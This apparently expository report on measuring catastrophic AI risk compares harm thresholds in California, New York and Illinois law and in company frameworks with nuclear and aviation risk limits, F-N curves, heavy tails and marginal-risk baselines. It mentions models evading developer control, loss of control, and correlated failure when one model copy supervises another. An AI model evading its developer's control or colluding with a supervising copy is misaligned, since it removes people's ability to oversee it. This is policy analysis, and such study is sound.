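Three American states have written a harm level into law. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear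 weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same levels and the same three kinds of conduct, and adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage to property. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the enacted definition as "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

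Companies have set their harm levels much higher. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anterola and colleagues still used that version in July 2026. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) reports that Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set similar levels. But that policy counted only devastation that a model "directly caused" and that would not have occurred without it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, most thoroughly in version 3.0 of February 2026, so the 2023 wording no longer binds the company.

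| Text | People | Money | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Takes effect January 2027 |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Published April 2025 |
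| Anthropic, version 1 | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Replaced |

The legal and company levels are far enough apart to reverse the comparison of systems A and B. If all the deaths occur in one incident, A has a 1 in 10 chance of passing the level in the three state laws, and B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. OpenAI's level is thousands of deaths, so A, which would cause 100, has no chance of passing it, and only B could.

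Each of these texts fixes the harm level $x$ but gives no number for the probability $P(L \ge x)$. The states use the words "foreseeable and material" instead, and their definitions don't settle whether a risk of one in a million a year qualifies. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber attacks, which Anterola and colleagues quote, is even less specific. It refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which combines an expected value with a severity level and gives a number for neither.

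### What a fixed level leaves out

Harm beyond the fixed level makes no difference to the metric. A safeguard that reduced the toll of system B's disaster from 10 million deaths to 1,000 would leave the chance of more than 50 deaths at one in a million. Another safeguard, which held system A's disasters to exactly 50 deaths, would reduce expected deaths only from 10 to 5 a year, but the chance of passing the legal level would drop from one in ten to zero. A developer that tried only to reduce that chance would spend its money on the safeguard for A.

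The chance of passing a harm level doesn't account for harm below that level, as in the earlier example of nearly seven million small frauds. It also depends on what counts as one incident. If a self-spreading program does $5 million of damage to each of a thousand companies over six months, that could count as one $5 billion incident or a thousand $5 million incidents. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" for reporting purposes but doesn't define "incident".

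The conduct requirement also excludes some very large harms. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack that causes $5 billion in damage, five times the legal level, the attack falls outside the definition on a plain reading. Deliberate misuse of this kind is one of the main reasons people worry about these models.

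Kasirzadeh's broader complaint is that harms can build up across models. Several models may each stay below a level but pass it together, or an attacker may combine models that are safe individually. Kasirzadeh also objects that the levels lack a rigorous justification, so companies can argue for whichever figure suits them. A company that wants lighter rules has a reason to propose a higher death toll. The history of SB 53 supports this second objection. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, set the level at more than 100 people. Halving it changed which risks the law covers, although the models were the same.

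These laws use the harm level mainly to determine which risks a developer must assess and report. A crude level is defensible for that purpose because developers need a boundary they can apply without estimating the whole tail. California also requires developers to report some events far below the level, including any loss of control over one of these models that causes death or bodily injury. A crude level is not defensible for ranking systems or choosing between safeguards, because the harm on either side of it can vary enormously.

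### Heavy tails

Exceedance curves differ in how quickly they fall. For adult height, the curve falls so fast that nobody is twice as tall as the average. For losses from earthquakes, wars and epidemics, it falls slowly, and the largest event on record may have caused more loss than all the others combined. A distribution has a heavy tail if its exceedance probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

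The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which

$$P(L \ge x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge m,$$

where $m$ is the smallest possible loss and the exponent $\alpha$ sets the weight of the tail. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The mean is $\alpha m/(\alpha-1)$ if $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

Suppose that successful attacks of some kind kill at least 10 people each, and that the tail exponent is 1.1. The mean is then 110 deaths per attack, and about 53% of it comes from the deadliest one in a thousand attacks, which each kill more than about 5,300 people. A record of 50 attacks has a 95% chance of containing no attack that deadly. Its average would then typically be around 51 deaths or less, under half the true mean. An analyst who relied on that average would underestimate the expected harm, and would usually see no sign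 of the error until a huge attack occurred.

Nor would a few more attacks settle the exponent. The next table shows what small differences in it do to each metric.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Chance that an attack kills at least 100 | Chance that it kills at least 1 million | Mean deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.3% | 1 in a million | 60 |
| 1.1 | 7.9% | 3.2 in a million | 110 |
| 1.05 | 8.9% | 5.6 in a million | 210 |
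| 1.0 | 10% | 10 in a million | Infinite |

Across the four rows, the chance of at least 100 deaths barely changes, while the mean goes from 60 to infinity. The strongest argument for using exceedance probabilities at moderate harm levels is that data can support estimates of them even when the mean can't be estimated. This advantage shrinks at higher levels: the chance of a million deaths varies tenfold across the same rows.

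The mean number of deaths cannot be infinite, because no attack can kill more people than exist. With an exponent of 1.0 and a cap of 8 billion deaths, the mean is about 215. But this figure depends on assuming that the heavy tail continues up to the cap, far beyond any attack in the record.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb tested whether epidemics have such a tail in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). They collected data on 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed at least 1,000 people, and analyzed them with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations. The tail was so heavy that the raw estimate implied an infinite mean. They therefore transformed the data to cap deaths at the world population, which gives a finite mean that still depends strongly on the extremes. They concluded that a forecast of the average epidemic is close to meaningless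 and that the extremes should guide policy.

We don't know how far this finding applies to an AI-assisted biological attack. Death tolls for ancient plagues are rough, though Cirillo and Taleb report that their result holds despite large errors in individual tolls. A more serious problem is that engineered attacks don't follow the same distribution as natural epidemics. Most attempts might fail before infecting anyone, and an attacker might choose a pathogen with properties that rarely evolve together. Their work still gives good reason to distrust any estimate of average pandemic deaths based on a short record or a thin-tailed model.

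### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman extended the problem of infinite means in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" combines two assumptions. First, people who estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data should use a distribution with a heavy tail, because the true spread may be larger than the spread in the data. Second, the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of consumption today to secure a little more in the future, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no answer.

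Suppose a catastrophe leaves consumption at half of today's level with probability 1/2, at a quarter with probability 1/4, at an eighth with probability 1/8, and so on, and that the harm of these outcomes is 1, 3, 7 and so on, roughly doubling each time consumption halves. The contributions to expected harm are then 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Because they approach 1, their sum is infinite. If consumption can't fall below about a thousandth of today's level, the expected harm is 10. If the floor is about a millionth, it is 20. The expected harm therefore depends on where the floor lies, and nobody has evidence about that.

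William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions on the tail and on people's preferences. If any chance of zero consumption were infinitely bad, society would have to spend all its resources on averting even the most remote disaster, such as a collision with a giant asteroid, which no society does. He also pointed out that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the harm from lost consumption has a limit, a heavy tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one.

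These replies refute the literal claim of infinite harm, which Weitzman himself had avoided by introducing a floor tied to the value people place on survival. They are much weaker against his practical warning that the result may depend mostly on assumptions about outcomes nobody has observed. Nordhaus's point about learning is also weaker for some AI risks than for climate change, because a pathogen or a self-spreading cyber attack can do most of its damage within weeks.

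### Modelling arrivals and losses separately

If so much depends on outcomes nobody has observed, analysts need some method of imagining them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose one that separates how often a disaster happens from how much it costs. They borrow a model from insurance, the compound Poisson process:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i,$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of disasters up to time $t$ and $Z_i$ is the loss from disaster $i$. Disasters arrive at an average rate $\lambda$ and have a mean loss $\xi$, so the expected loss is $\lambda\xi$ per year.

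For disasters that have already happened, an analyst can estimate $\lambda$ by counting events and $\xi$ by averaging their losses. There are no AI catastrophes to count, so Carpenter and colleagues sort possible events into those observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has thought of. In each round of their procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of one disaster and sends it to a separate group of experienced underwriters, who estimate its probability and the loss it would cause. The agency then publishes the story with the revised risk estimate. Over many rounds, events move from the unthought-of category into the imagined one.

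Carpenter and colleagues base their stories on the United States government's terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and direction specified. The government asks mainly for losses, so the exercise covers severity but gives little information about frequency. They sketch an AI equivalent in which a terrorist uses a chemistry model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride in.

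Suppose the underwriters put the rate of such attacks at 1 in 500 a year and the mean loss at $4 billion. The expected loss is $8 million a year. If they also judge that one attack in ten would cost at least $10 billion, the risk of an attack that large is about 1 in 5,000 a year. In general, the chance of at least one event of size $x$ or more within $T$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T\,P(Z \ge x)},$$

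or about 0.2% here over ten years. This is the form of probability that the state laws leave blank, since it refers to the size of a single incident and not to a yearly total. To calculate it, the underwriters must supply a range of losses, because a mean loss alone is not enough.

The separation also makes it easier to see what a safeguard does. Monitoring laboratory supplies would mostly lower $\lambda$, while warning passengers would mostly lower $\xi$. Halving either one halves the expected loss, but halving $\lambda$ would do so by making attacks of every size half as frequent. If every loss were half as large instead, attacks that now cost between $10 billion and $20 billion would fall below the $10 billion level.

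Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who mostly ignores imagined disasters will understate the expected loss. If the analyst counts only a quarter of the subway risk, the estimate will be $6 million too low. The proof assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which nobody can check because there are no real attacks to compare against. Vivid stories could also frighten people into overestimating. Carpenter and colleagues argue plausibly that independent underwriters would be sceptical of the stories, but they assume in their model, without explaining why, that underwriters correct themselves more as the imagined disaster gets larger.

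Heavy tails are also a problem because the model requires a finite mean loss, and its results on uncertainty require a finite variance, which a Pareto distribution lacks when its exponent is 2 or less. Losses as heavy-tailed as the epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb studied would violate both conditions unless someone capped them. The procedure is valuable because it can add disasters nobody had considered to the list, but for the most extreme of them, $\lambda\xi$ is no more reliable than the guess about how bad the worst case could be.

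### Extinction

If severity means deaths among people now alive, the worst case is capped at about 8.2 billion deaths. A system with a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of causing human extinction would then have an expected toll of 820 deaths a year. A system with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing a million people would have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. By this measure, the system that could cause extinction is slightly less harmful.

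Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that such a count misses most of what extinction would destroy. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might last for a very long time. He thought most people would believe the opposite. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom calculated that at least $10^{16}$ people could still live if Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year would then mean an expected loss of a billion lives a year, more than a million times the earlier figure of 820.

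Much of this depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If other dangers carried a constant 1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity would last about 100 more years on average. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 13 billion more people would be born in that time. Adding them to those now alive raises the expected toll from 820 to about 2,100 a year, which already reverses the comparison with the other system.

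Some philosophers reject the addition. Jan Narveson held that morality is concerned with making people happy, not with creating happy people. On this view, someone who is never born loses nothing, so extinction harms only those who die and anyone who would grieve for them. A difficulty for the strictest version is that a policy that left people in the 23rd century miserable would wrong nobody if it also changed who was born. But counting every possible future life also has awkward results. With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 10,000 expected lives, and no test or expert panel could detect a reduction that small. Anyone willing to claim such a reduction could use it to justify almost any expense.

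An analyst can avoid the dispute over the value of future lives by reporting the yearly probability of extinction separately, as the exceedance probability at the highest possible harm level. People on both sides can still agree on that number or argue about the evidence for it. But a regulator who can afford to make only one of the two systems safer still has to decide whether future lives count.

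## Risk limits from nuclear power and aviation, and the unit of exposure

The American state laws on AI specify a level of harm but not a probability. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical plants and airliners have specified both for decades, and some researchers want to adapt their limits to AI. A limit that specifies both the likelihood and the severity of harm is called a risk threshold.

### Individual and societal risk

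Individual risk is one person's chance of dying from an activity in a year. Societal risk is the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once. Analysts draw it as an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency $F$ of accidents that kill $N$ or more people against $N$. The curve is an exceedance curve that uses frequency instead of probability, and the two are almost equal for rare accidents.

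Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills everyone living within a kilometre. Each neighbour's individual risk is 1 in 10,000 a year whether there are five neighbours or five thousand, but the F-N curve ends at five deaths in the first case and at five thousand in the second.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out limits for individual risk and for accidents that kill many people in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, however large the benefits. A yearly risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. For comparison, HSE put the yearly risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100. An accident that kills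 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) keeps the two individual risk limits for the public in its consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). It adds a stricter societal limit for accidents that kill at least 100 people, including those who die of radiation exposure years later. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR reactor design estimates both individual risk and the frequency of accidents with more than 100 deaths.

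Under the best-known aviation limit, which is American, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Jonkman, van Gelder and Vrijling (2003) describe the Dutch societal guideline for hazardous plants in their survey, *An Overview of Quantitative Risk Measures for Loss of Life and Economic Damage*.

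| Source and harm | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 | Person |
| HSE, accident that kills 50 or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year | Industrial site, pipeline or railway line |
| ONR draft, accidents that kill 100 or more | Unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year, no regulatory focus below 1 in 10 million | Nuclear site |
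| Netherlands, accident that kills 100 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | Hazardous plant |
| US aviation, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour, for each kind of failure |

Regulators derived at least two of these numbers from what an existing industry was already doing. HSE based its figure for 50 deaths on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The aviation figure began with the accident record. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four accidents per million flying hours in the 1970s, and a tenth of them were attributable to aircraft systems. Regulators wanted to bring that rate, about four per 10 million hours, below one per 10 million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last step was to assume that a large aircraft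 has 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, and to allow each a hundredth of that limit, or one in a billion per hour.

If an aircraft had 1,000 fatal kinds of failure, each exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, it would have one such accident per million hours on average, ten times the intended rate. AI has neither an accident record nor an agreed count of the kinds of failure, so a developer that adopted the one in a billion limit without a list of failures would not know what total risk it was accepting.

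### The slope of an F-N limit

A limit at 50 deaths doesn't say how often an accident may kill 500. Regulators extend it by drawing a line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where

$$F(N) = \frac{C}{N^{n}}$$

is straight and falls with slope $-n$. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1 for major chemical hazards. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the British line is $F \times N = 0.01$, and accidents with 500 or more deaths may happen no more than once in 50,000 years. The Dutch line has a slope of −2, with $F \times N^2 = 0.001$. The British line is 1,000 times more permissive than the Dutch at 100 deaths, and 10,000 times more permissive at 1,000 deaths.

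The slope strongly affects the comparison between the earlier systems A (a 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing 100 people) and B (a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 10 million).

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $F \times N$ | 10 | 10 |
| Times over the British line | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $F \times N^2$ | 1,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Times over the Dutch line | 1 million | 100 billion |

A and B are equally bad with a slope of −1, but B is 100,000 times worse with a slope of −2. To meet the Dutch line, B's yearly probability would have to fall to one in $10^{17}$. No test or body of experience could demonstrate a probability that low, so at that scale the line amounts to a ban. HSE warned that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so extending either line to 10 million deaths goes far beyond the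 use its designers intended.

The argument for a steeper slope is that one large accident can do more damage than many small ones with the same total death toll, because it overwhelms hospitals and destroys whole communities. But using a steeper slope to set priorities can lead to more deaths. A regulator that used $F \times N^2$ to decide where to spend money would value saving 10 expected lives a year by eliminating system A no more than saving 0.0001 by cutting B's probability by one part in 100,000. In guidance since withdrawn, HSE reported that research had cast doubt on building such an aversion to large accidents into the formula, and it preferred to use expected deaths to judge whether a plant's safety measures were sufficient.

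Under the British line, which has a slope of −1, each tenfold range of $N$ adds the same expected harm, about 0.023 deaths a year. A plant exactly on the line therefore has as many expected deaths from accidents that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people as from those that kill between 10 and 100. The curve for a chemical plant stops at its largest possible accident, but nobody knows where the curve for a general-purpose AI model stops.

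### As low as reasonably practicable

A British operator whose risk is below the upper limit but above the broadly acceptable level must still make that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE reduced this to two questions for the operator: what more can I do, and why have I not done it? Cost is a sufficient reason for not doing more only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

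Suppose Heron's developer could buy a filter that would prevent 0.5 expected deaths a year, at an annual cost of £2 million. The guidance valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is £825,000 a year and the cost is 2.4 times as large. The guidance assumed that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit rises with the risk, from a minimum of 1 to a suggested maximum of 10. The developer would therefore have to buy the filter if its risk were near the top of the middle region, but could refuse if its risk were near the bottom.

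ALARP gives a company a reason to keep reducing risk after it has met a limit, which a plain limit does not. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and less innovation. The vagueness would be worse for AI because there may be no established good practice for a newly released model. HSE starts with established good practice, which it expects operators to follow regardless of their risk estimates, and turns to cost calculations mainly where good practice is missing or inadequate.

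### Why individual risk fails for a global technology

If the victims of systems A and B could be anyone on Earth, each system gives the average person a yearly risk of about 1.2 in a billion (10 expected deaths a year divided by 8.2 billion people). That is about 800 times lower than the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, even though both systems exceed the British societal line by a factor of a thousand.

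In an extinction event, everyone dies, so each person's risk equals the probability of the event. A system with a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of causing extinction would therefore be at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, even though its expected toll would be 8,200 deaths a year. HSE noted that a low average risk to each individual can add up to a total that society rejects. Its individual limits exist mainly for fairness, so that nobody has to bear a very high risk for the benefit of others. They would still be useful for an AI system that endangered a small group, such as the patients of one hospital, but they can't serve as the main limit on catastrophic risk.

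### What counts as a plant

A societal limit also needs a unit of exposure. Suppose a regulator allows each AI model a one in a million chance per year of causing a disaster. If 300 models are in use and each just meets the limit, the chance of a disaster is about 3 in 10,000 per year. Nobody has approved that total risk, which rises as more models are released.

The same is true of chemical plants, but it matters less there because a plant endangers the people around it. A new plant in Scotland adds nothing to the risk of a family in Kent, whereas all 300 models may endanger the same population. The unit still matters for people who live near several plants. Koessler and colleagues quote the British nuclear figures per plant-year, and on that reading someone who lives near two plants could face twice the limit.

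A limit per model is also easy to evade, because a developer could replace one general model with ten specialised ones and claim a separate allowance for each. HSE prevented this in industry by counting all of a company's chemical units at one location as a single activity. The nearest AI equivalent would be to count everything one developer has released, including modified versions, which gives a limit per developer-year. This removes the incentive to split models but still doesn't cap the total risk across developers.

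To cap the total risk, a regulator would have to start with a total limit and divide it up, as aviation did. If it accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster from all AI models together, each of 300 models could be allowed a yearly chance of 1 in 3 million. If the number of models doubled, each model's allowance would have to halve, including those of models already in use. The regulator would also have to decide whether a small developer should get the same allowance as a large one.

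A yearly rate is also awkward because developers replace models quickly. A model in use for three months at a rate of four in a million per year has only a one in a million chance of causing a disaster in that time. The developer might say that it meets a yearly limit of one in a million, although four such models in a row would bring the year's risk to four times that limit. In its draft, ONR guards against this argument from plant operators by telling inspectors not to accept a short duration as the only justification for a higher risk, and not to accept averaging the risk over a longer period.

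### What counts as a flight-hour

A large AI service handles far more requests than an airliner fleet flies hours, although the request looks like the natural counterpart of the flight-hour. If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total. At a rate of one in a billion per hour, a given catastrophic failure has about a 6% chance of ever happening in that fleet. An AI service with a billion requests a day handles 60 million of them in under an hour and a half, and a failure rate of one in a billion per request would mean one failure a day on average.

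How alarming that is depends on how much harm each failure causes. If the model answers one dangerous chemistry question a day that it should have refused, most of those answers will cause no harm. If each daily failure killed someone, 365 people would die each year even though the service met the strictest limit in aviation.

Requests are a particularly poor unit of exposure for misuse. An attacker may spend weeks on an attack and send thousands of requests, none of which is harmful by itself. The rate of dangerous answers per request also falls whenever harmless traffic grows. If a developer adds its model to a popular email program and requests double, the rate halves, though attackers receive as many dangerous answers as before.

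Aviation has a milder version of this problem. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains that the rate per flight-hour is an average over the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Analysts normally calculate it by dividing the probability of failure on a typical flight by the flight's length in hours. The website MathPages compares two systems that each have a 1 in 100 million chance of catastrophic failure on a ten-hour flight, or one in a billion per hour. The first system's risk grows in proportion to time in the air, while the second's is the same on every flight, whatever its length. On two-hour flights, the first system's rate stays at one in a billion per hour, but the second's rises to five in a billion.

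The choice of unit also matters for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. If an agent's main danger is that it misunderstands its permissions at the start of a task, a rate per hour measured on day-long tasks will understate the risk of using it for many short ones. A rate per task would be better for that danger, while a rate per hour would suit one that accumulates as the agent works.

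### Copies that fail together

Using a rate per hour or per request also assumes that failures are independent. An engine fault in one aircraft usually does not affect others. Copies of an AI model have the same learned parameters, so an input that causes one copy to fail may cause all of them to fail.

Suppose 1,000 copies of Heron each have a one in a million chance per day of a failure that kills one person. If the copies fail independently, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that somebody dies, and practically no chance that a thousand people do. If all the copies fail together, there is a one in a million chance each day that a thousand people die. Both cases have the same rate per copy and the same expected deaths, 0.001 a day, but $F \times N^2$ is a thousand times larger when the copies fail together. A regulator that receives only the rate per copy can't tell whether the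 copies fail independently or together.

The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Designers must assume that any single failure will occur, however improbable it seems, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. Under this rule, a developer that used one copy of Heron to supervise another would have to assume that both fail at once. It could not multiply a 1 in 1,000 failure rate for the worker by a 1 in 1,000 rate for the supervisor and claim a combined rate of 1 in 1,000,000. This rule transfers to AI more easily than the other aviation rules because it doesn't require estimating a tiny probability.

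### The dispute over the analogy

Koessler and colleagues would adapt these limits to AI, but only to guide decisions until risk estimates improve. One of their reasons is that companies are tempted to judge a risk acceptable once they have measured it, and a limit set in advance makes this harder. A limit on harm also lets developers choose their own safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing fast. According to Ziosi and colleagues, work that adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation to AI is still uncommon, but Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) have adapted methods of risk analysis, and Campos and colleagues (2025) have adapted a whole risk management framework.

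Supporters can also point to how the British nuclear limits began. HSE recalled that many experts had opposed publishing any account of tolerable risk because they thought the numbers were too uncertain and too hard for people to understand. HSE published one anyway, reasoning that people were already worried and should know how large the risks were.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, is more sceptical about general-purpose models. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argued that safety analysis depends on a defined operating environment, and that without one a model has too many possible uses for its risk to be evaluated. An aircraft has a fixed set of functions, and a crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and combine its failure rate with those of other parts. A language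 model has no fixed set of functions, no comparable limit on the harm it could cause, and no parts that can be tested in this way. Koessler and colleagues concede much of this, and add that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates.

The aviation and nuclear limits also do not cover misuse. The FAA's analysis includes external events such as bird strikes and lightning but explicitly leaves out sabotage and other intentional acts, and ONR deals with security in a separate set of principles. Anyone who quotes the one-in-a-billion figure or the British nuclear figures as a standard for how often an AI-assisted terrorist attack may succeed is therefore applying limits on accidents to intentional acts.

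Both industries also have rules for when they can't estimate a probability. The FAA exempts evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because emergencies vary too much, and instead requires specific design features or demonstrations of reliability. ONR's draft lets inspectors focus on the hazard when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For an AI model, that would mean assessing what the model can do and requiring safeguards to match, without waiting for a credible F-N curve.

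## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A developer that can't credibly estimate the absolute risk from a model may still be able to estimate its marginal risk, the difference the model makes compared with a chosen baseline.

The idea of marginal risk in AI policy draws heavily on a debate about open models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offered what Ziosi and colleagues call an initial framework for assessing how much risk open models add beyond that from closed models and sources other than AI. For example, if every university library holds the recipe for a poison, a model that repeats it adds little risk.

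### Why measure a difference

European transport regulators already make this kind of comparison under a principle called GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon", or "globally at least as good"), which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A regulator can use it to approve new railway signals without anyone having to agree on an acceptable number of deaths.

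GAMAB suits cases where a new system replaces an old one. If new signals replace old ones and are no more dangerous, the total risk doesn't rise. But a new AI model is usually added to the models already in use, so it can raise the total risk even if it is only as dangerous as each of them.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also deals with replacements. It recommends that organisations compare an AI system with the process it would replace, because the correct answers needed to grade either one are often missing, especially for old processes that people consider safe by convention. Suppose a benefits office wants an AI system to take over its fraud checks, and nobody knows which of 10,000 past claims were fraudulent. If the staff and the system reach the same verdict on 9,800 claims, they are either both right or both wrong on each of those, so their error rates can differ by at most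 two percentage points. The office needs to investigate only the other 200 claims to learn which makes fewer errors, although it still won't know the error rate of either.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to catastrophes in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, but a comparison may be meaningful even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain.

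This advantage is smaller than it looks, because interpreting a relative increase in risk requires a baseline probability, which for most catastrophes is about as hard to estimate as the absolute risk. A trial might show that Heron doubles the share of chemistry students who produce a workable plan for an attack. But doubling the chance of disaster adds a thousand times more risk if the baseline is one in a thousand than if it is one in a million. Koessler and colleagues insist on stating marginal risk in absolute terms because the same percentage rise means far more deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks.

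Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense. Without AI, nobody can lose control of an AI system, so the marginal risk compared with a world without AI is the whole risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyber attacks, and not for dangers that AI creates.

### One model, five baselines

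Suppose Heron's developer wants to release a successor, Heron 2. A panel estimates the yearly probability of a chemical attack that kills at least 100 people, given the best tool attackers can get. If that tool is Heron 2, the estimate is 40 in 10,000.

| Baseline: the best tool available is | Risk at baseline (per 10,000) | Marginal risk of Heron 2 (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and books, with no modern AI | 10 | 30 |
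| The best AI models of 2023 | 12 | 28 |
| The developer's last model, Heron | 30 | 10 |
| A competitor's model, Osprey | 39 | 1 |

Depending on the baseline, the developer could truthfully say that Heron 2 quadruples the risk or that it raises the risk by less than 3%. If a regulator let each release add at most 5 in 10,000 to the risk, Heron 2 would pass only when compared with Osprey.

A human baseline doesn't fit into the table because it compares performance on tasks, not levels of risk. Suppose Heron 2 scores 70% on a test of practical chemistry, on which specialists score 80% and undergraduates 35%. The model adds nothing over a specialist but doubles an undergraduate's score, so the right comparison depends on whom the attackers could otherwise recruit.

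Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines a human baseline with a fixed-year AI baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would have to recruit in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) sort baselines for marginal risk into two groups. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies.

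Comparing Heron 2 with web search shows how far AI has raised the danger since people had only search engines and books. Comparing it with Osprey instead shows what would change if the developer cancelled Heron 2 and everyone else carried on as before. The second comparison seems more relevant to a decision about one release, which is why some companies use their competitors' models as a baseline.

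### The argument for a competitor baseline

Suppose Heron 2 has a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions and Osprey has none. Heron 2's developer might reason that attackers can already use Osprey, so a second model of similar ability adds little danger. If a developer is responsible only for the risk it adds, it may weaken the filter.

Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable. If the filter costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly risk only from 40 to 39 in 10,000, the developer might prevent more attacks by spending the money on screening chemical purchases. Safeguards also take time, and the only company with strict ones may lose customers to less careful competitors. Anthropic adds that if one developer paused to improve safety while others moved ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would also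 lose its ability to do safety research on the latest models.

### Judging a competitor's model

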